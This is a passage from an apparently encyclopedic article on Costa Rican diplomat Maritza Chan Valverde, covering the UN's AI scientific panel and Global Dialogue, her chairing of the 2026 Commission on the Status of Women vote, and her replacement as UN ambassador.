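The Secretary-General's open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 people he recommended, 19 women and 21 men. This time the United States demanded a vote, calling the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*).

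The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. It had only four months to prepare for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and issued a preliminary report. Presenting its findings, Bengio said that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely setting the speed and direction of AI development (ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*).

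El Salvador and Estonia provided the co-chairs of the dialogue, so Chan Valverde had no formal part in running it. A call for people to help lead the thematic discussions brought 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organizations, according to a letter from the co-chairs (United Nations (2026)).

### Whether the design exposes science to politics

In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, published soon after the adoption, Rahimi-Midani (2025) warned that the panel could lose credibility before its first report if governments bargained over its members. He quoted Iran's view that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". He also complained that the co-facilitators had invited outside groups to only two short meetings in eight months, and that the limit on how many members could share a nationality or affiliation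 might exclude some of the best scientists.

Oweke criticized the resolution for leaving out detailed rules on drafting, review and conflicts of interest. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels have plenaries of governments that set such rules. For the AI panel, governments could not agree on them and settled for what he called a "vague resolution". The experts therefore had to write their own procedures while preparing an annual report, mostly in online meetings.

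The UN replies that the members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose their interests and do not need UN approval for their findings. Oweke acknowledged that the lack of rules also has an advantage, because the experts are free to decide how to work. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers, and its full reports take six or seven years. Governments have no such power over the AI panel, which can report every year.

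Governments therefore have more influence over who sits on the panel than over what it writes. Ukraine abstained in February 2026 because of an expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at large American technology companies. The resolution requires people to declare such interests but does not disqualify them. Governments also keep some power over the panel's future, since they can reconsider its terms in 2027 and much of its funding may depend on voluntary contributions. The General Assembly still appointed the Secretary-General's whole list despite an objection from the United States, which suggests the selection procedure can withstand some political pressure.

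### Her public statements on AI

Costa Rica's position on AI came mainly from its government in San José. Foreign Minister André Tinoco (2025) told the General Assembly on 24 September 2025 that AI governance was one of the three main challenges facing the world. His speech made the subject a national priority a month after the resolution passed, and gives some context for the claim by Chan Valverde's mission that she was a leading advocate of rules for AI. She was promoting a cause her government had adopted, as she had done with disarmament.

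In her letters as co-facilitator, Chan announced meetings, introduced drafts and asked governments to be flexible, but gave no opinions about AI. Spain's representative was more outspoken after the February 2026 vote. Speaking for both Spain and Costa Rica, the representative said that AI required rules "that no State can build by itself" and quoted the Spanish prime minister's remark that AI "cannot be ungovernable".

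Chan Valverde's own remarks about the negotiations focused on how governments had reached agreement. Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?* described both ambassadors as proud of finishing in six months, which was fast for the UN, but the full process took just over seven months from the first consultation to the adoption. On 13 October 2025 she briefed member states on what Costa Rica had learned from chairing and co-facilitating negotiations, including which practices had worked and which problems kept recurring (United Nations' *Remarks by Permanent Representative of Costa Rica to Member States* (2025)). In an interview for International IDEA's *Democracy and Human Rights in a Changing World*, she also discussed AI governance, women's role in peacebuilding, and how small states can influence international politics.

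## Other UN offices and her replacement in 2026

Chan Valverde also held offices in UN bodies that deal with children, development, humanitarian aid and women's rights. The most prominent was chair of the Commission on the Status of Women, a body of member states that meets yearly on gender equality. In March 2026 she presided when the commission voted on its main annual text for the first time. Less than three months later, Costa Rica's new president complained about gender debates at the UN when explaining why she was replacing Chan Valverde as ambassador.

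### Children, development and humanitarian aid

Chan Valverde was president of UNICEF's Executive Board in 2022, according to the United Nations mission biography. The board's 36 member states approve the agency's budget and country programmes and supervise its management. The presidency lasts a calendar year and usually goes to a Permanent Representative, but she was deputy ambassador until 14 August. Her predecessor, Carazo, may therefore have started the term and she may have finished it. If so, she would have presided over only the last of the board's three sessions that year.

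In 2023 she represented the Latin American and Caribbean states as a vice-president of the board that supervises the UN Development Programme, the UN Population Fund and the UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS). A vice-president helps plan the board's meetings and consults the governments of the region. UNOPS, which manages construction and purchasing for other organizations, was then carrying out reforms after losing millions of dollars on failed investments. The biography doesn't describe what she did on the board.

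She was also a vice-president of ECOSOC, the council that coordinates the UN's economic, social and humanitarian work. The biography dates her election to 2025, but Maritza Chan's *Costa Rica Concludes ECOSOC Vice-Presidency with Bureau Handover*, on her website, lists her as an officer for 2024–2025, which is consistent with ECOSOC terms beginning each July. She was responsible for the humanitarian segment, an annual meeting where governments and aid agencies discuss how to coordinate emergency relief. Her website credits Costa Rica with "a pivotal role in advancing inclusive multilateralism" but gives no example.

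That year she also chaired the First Committee and co-led the AI talks. In March 2026 she publicly thanked Luis José, a colleague at the mission, calling him "the kind of person on whom results actually depend".

She also sat on the board of the UN Democracy Fund, which finances civil society projects, and on an advisory council of the International Peace Institute, a research organization in New York. The mission's biography lists both of these smaller positions without dates.

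### The 2025 declaration and her own commitments

Chan Valverde was a vice-chair of the 45-member Commission on the Status of Women at its 2025 session. Her mission says that she and Cabo Verde led the talks on a political declaration, which governments adopted by consensus. The declaration marked 30 years since the Beijing Declaration and Platform for Action, the UN's broadest agreement on women's rights. The United Nations' *Commission on the Status of Women*, a page of press summaries, confirms the adoption but does not mention who led the talks.

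She also made two personal commitments through International Gender Champions, a network of senior officials, according to its profile *Maritza Chan-Valverde*. For 2025–2026 she promised to mentor at least six women a year who were starting careers in fields such as disarmament and international law. Each woman would attend a high-level UN meeting and produce work such as a policy brief or a draft statement. She also promised to make at least ten statements on how weapons affect women and girls differently. She planned to cite article 7(4) of the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires exporters to consider the risk of gender-based violence. The profile does not report whether she met these goals.

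### The vote of March 2026

Chan Valverde chaired the Commission's 70th session, from 9 to 19 March 2026. Its main task was to adopt non-binding policy recommendations to governments, called "agreed conclusions", on women's access to justice. Two of her vice-chairs, Noah Oehri of Liechtenstein and Flavia Umulisa of Rwanda, led the negotiations. They sent out a first draft on 22 January and held three rounds of open consultations.

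The Commission had always adopted its agreed conclusions by consensus, usually at the end of the session. In 2026 it considered them on the first afternoon. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, which is machine-generated and contains errors, the United States asked Chan Valverde to postpone the text and then to withdraw it. The US delegate objected to wording on gender, sexual and reproductive health, and the regulation of AI, and complained that the draft had been out for less than 24 hours. Chan Valverde replied that governments had received it on 7 March, with some revisions the next day.

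Nigeria, speaking for a group of countries, supported a delay. Russia also supported one, although it accepted the text. Egypt asked for a ten-minute break and Saudi Arabia for ten or fifteen minutes, but Chan Valverde said she and her vice-chairs had decided to proceed. At the small-arms conference in 2024, by contrast, delegates had taken a break before reaching consensus.

This time the United States proposed eight amendments. Among other changes, they would have tied the word "gender" to biological sex, removed references to reparations and deleted a paragraph on economic sanctions. The Netherlands, on behalf of the European Union, moved to vote on all eight together, and the Commission agreed by 26 votes to 11, with 5 abstentions. It then rejected the amendments by 26 to 1, with 14 abstentions.

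The agreed conclusions passed by 37 votes to 1, with Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Mali, Mauritania and Saudi Arabia abstaining (Cullinan, 2026, *Only US Votes Against Women's Rights Document at UN Commission*). UN Women's *Governments reach a powerful global agreement to strengthen access to justice* (2026) said they were adopted "by broad consensus", which is misleading because the governments had voted. The UN's own news service reported the count and the break with tradition (Mishra, 2026, *UN commission opens with focus on justice for women and girls*).

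Governments disagreed about whether Chan Valverde should have waited. Egypt thought "a few more hours" could have saved the consensus. Mexico answered that consensus must not become a veto and said the United States had joined the negotiations only at the second revised draft. The US delegation later said it had held many discussions with the chair and made its limits clear.

The votes partly support her decision. No other country voted for the eight amendments, so a text acceptable to the United States would probably have lost passages that most members wanted to keep. But the single vote did not show that some members partly agreed with the US. Egypt and Nigeria abstained because they liked only some of the amendments. Nigeria and Pakistan voted for the conclusions but criticized how the Commission had adopted them.

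The text was ten pages long, shorter than in earlier years. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, said it was the first to recognize community justice workers and paralegals, who help women where lawyers and courts are out of reach. It also covered women in prison and, according to Cullinan, included new language on AI governance. Josefina Sabate, an Argentine activist, praised Chan Valverde for getting a document adopted at all. Another activist, Maitree Muzumdar, complained that governments had treated access to justice as a technical matter and ignored the conditions that produce injustice.

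The dispute continued on the last day. In the United Nations' *17th plenary meeting* (2026), the United States accused the chair and her two negotiators of showing no desire for consensus, and said it would therefore no longer leave the room to let a text on women, girls and HIV pass without a vote. The Commission adopted the text by 43 votes to 1.

The United States also submitted its own resolution on the meaning of "gender". Belgium, speaking for 26 EU countries, objected that nobody had been consulted and moved that the Commission take no action. The motion passed 23 to 3, with 17 abstentions. Italy and Czechia then asked to explain their votes. The secretariat advised that the rules did not allow this, but Chan Valverde let both speak on points of order. They said they shared the US view of gender. Their statements and the 17 abstentions suggest that the United States was less isolated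 on this subject than the 37 to 1 vote implied.

In her closing remarks, *The headwinds are strong but our shared resolve to advance women's rights*, Bahous (2026) thanked Chan Valverde and gave "special thanks" to Oehri and Umulisa for their work on the text. The Dominican ambassador, whom the Commission had just elected as its next chair, called Chan Valverde's leadership and negotiating ability crucial to the text's approval. Diplomats thank the outgoing chair at the end of almost every session, so it is more telling that Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Russia had thanked her on the first day while objecting to the vote.

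### The replacement

Laura Fernández became president in May 2026. At the end of the month, her government announced in a press release that Boris Marchegiani, a tourism businessman, would replace Chan Valverde as ambassador in New York. It also announced that Mario Zamora, a former security minister, would go to the UN in Geneva, and Arnoldo André, the previous foreign minister, to the Organization of American States.

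Marchegiani had no diplomatic career. He had been secretary-general of the governing Sovereign People's Party and its largest contributor in 2025, the year before Fernández won the presidency. He had also paid for billboards demanding the resignations of the president of the Supreme Court, the attorney general and the comptroller general, who audits public spending.

At a press conference on 3 June, a reporter asked Fernández what diplomatic experience Marchegiani had. Herrera reported that Fernández said she had replaced the ambassador because she wanted "a turn" in Costa Rica's work at the UN. She complained that the country's representatives were discussing "gender ideology", pronouns and same-sex marriage. She no longer wanted Costa Rica in forums on rights and diversity, subjects on which she thought it was already up to date. She also rejected the 2030 Agenda, the UN's plan for sustainable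 development, and described Marchegiani as an energy specialist and a well-known tourism entrepreneur. She said that most of her ambassadors were career diplomats and that she would appoint outsiders only as an exception, for delicate tasks.

Fernández's explanation omits that, until May, the mission's instructions came from the government of Rodrigo Chaves, in which she had been planning minister. In 2023 she signed a document that called the 2030 Agenda the most strategic in the world, according to La Nación's *Laura Fernández pasó de impulsar la Agenda 2030 como ministra a rechazarla*. A new president is free to change policy, but Chan Valverde had not personally chosen the positions Fernández criticized. Chan Valverde was also not speaking for Costa Rica when she spoke as chair of the Commission on the Status of Women.

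One objection to the appointments was that they rewarded political allies. When Chaves took office in 2022, he accused the previous government of treating embassies as political spoils. El Financiero's *Rodrigo Chaves criticó el 'botín político' con las embajadas* pointed out that his movement was now sending its former ministers and donors abroad. La Nación's *Laura Fernández defiende nombramiento de donante del PPSO, Boris Marchegiani, como embajador* also emphasized the donations and billboards.

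In a column of 12 June, *La visión presidencial de la ONU es reduccionista*, Eduardo Ulibarri, the former ambassador in New York, set aside the question of who should represent the country and criticized the president's idea of the UN. He wrote that the UN was neither a discussion group on sexual diversity nor a body focused on energy and tourism, and that its foundations were peace and security, human rights, development and international law. Ulibarri had been Chan Valverde's superior, but his argument does not depend on her merits.

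Manuel Tovar, then foreign minister, defended the appointments on 3 July in an interview reported by Villalobos (2026) in *Canciller*. He argued that anyone able to serve as a minister should be able to serve as an ambassador, which covered Zamora and André but not Marchegiani, who had not been a minister. Tovar defended Marchegiani's appointment by citing his US doctorate, his great intellectual ability and a view of foreign policy that matched the government's, though a career diplomat would also have had to follow the government's policy. Tovar also denied that the government was handing out posts as favours, and said that political appointments had fallen under Chaves. He lost his job in September, during what La Nación's *Una destitución en el peor momento para la diplomacia de Costa Rica* called a key week for the country's diplomacy.

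Neither Fernández nor Tovar cited Chan Valverde's work on AI or disarmament as a reason for replacing her. The closest connection is to the Commission on the Status of Women, where the United States had also complained of "gender ideology" in March. But Fernández did not mention the Commission in her explanation, and the similar wording does not show that the vote influenced her.

### After New York

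UN Photo's *Permanent Representative of Costa Rica Pays Farewell Call on Secretary-General* shows Chan Valverde's farewell call on António Guterres. The picture was online by 25 June 2026, so the call took place by then. The public records found do not give her last day in office.

Marchegiani was in the post by 28 September, when he addressed the General Assembly. La Nación's *Rebeca Grynspan y Nicaragua marcaron el breve discurso ante la ONU* reported that he spoke mainly about Nicaragua and Rebeca Grynspan, the Costa Rican candidate to succeed Guterres. He was still ambassador in late November, when he defended her candidacy against Republican members of the US Congress who wanted it vetoed (Villalobos, 2026, *Embajador ante ONU defiende candidatura de Rebeca Grynspan*).

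As a career diplomat, Chan Valverde could lose her post in New York without leaving the foreign service. In July, Tovar said that the ministry was reviewing career diplomats' qualifications and would fill the remaining posts within weeks. By August, Chan Valverde was the ministry's head of disarmament. The government had kept her in the field she knew best, so it is unlikely that she lost the New York post because of her disarmament work.
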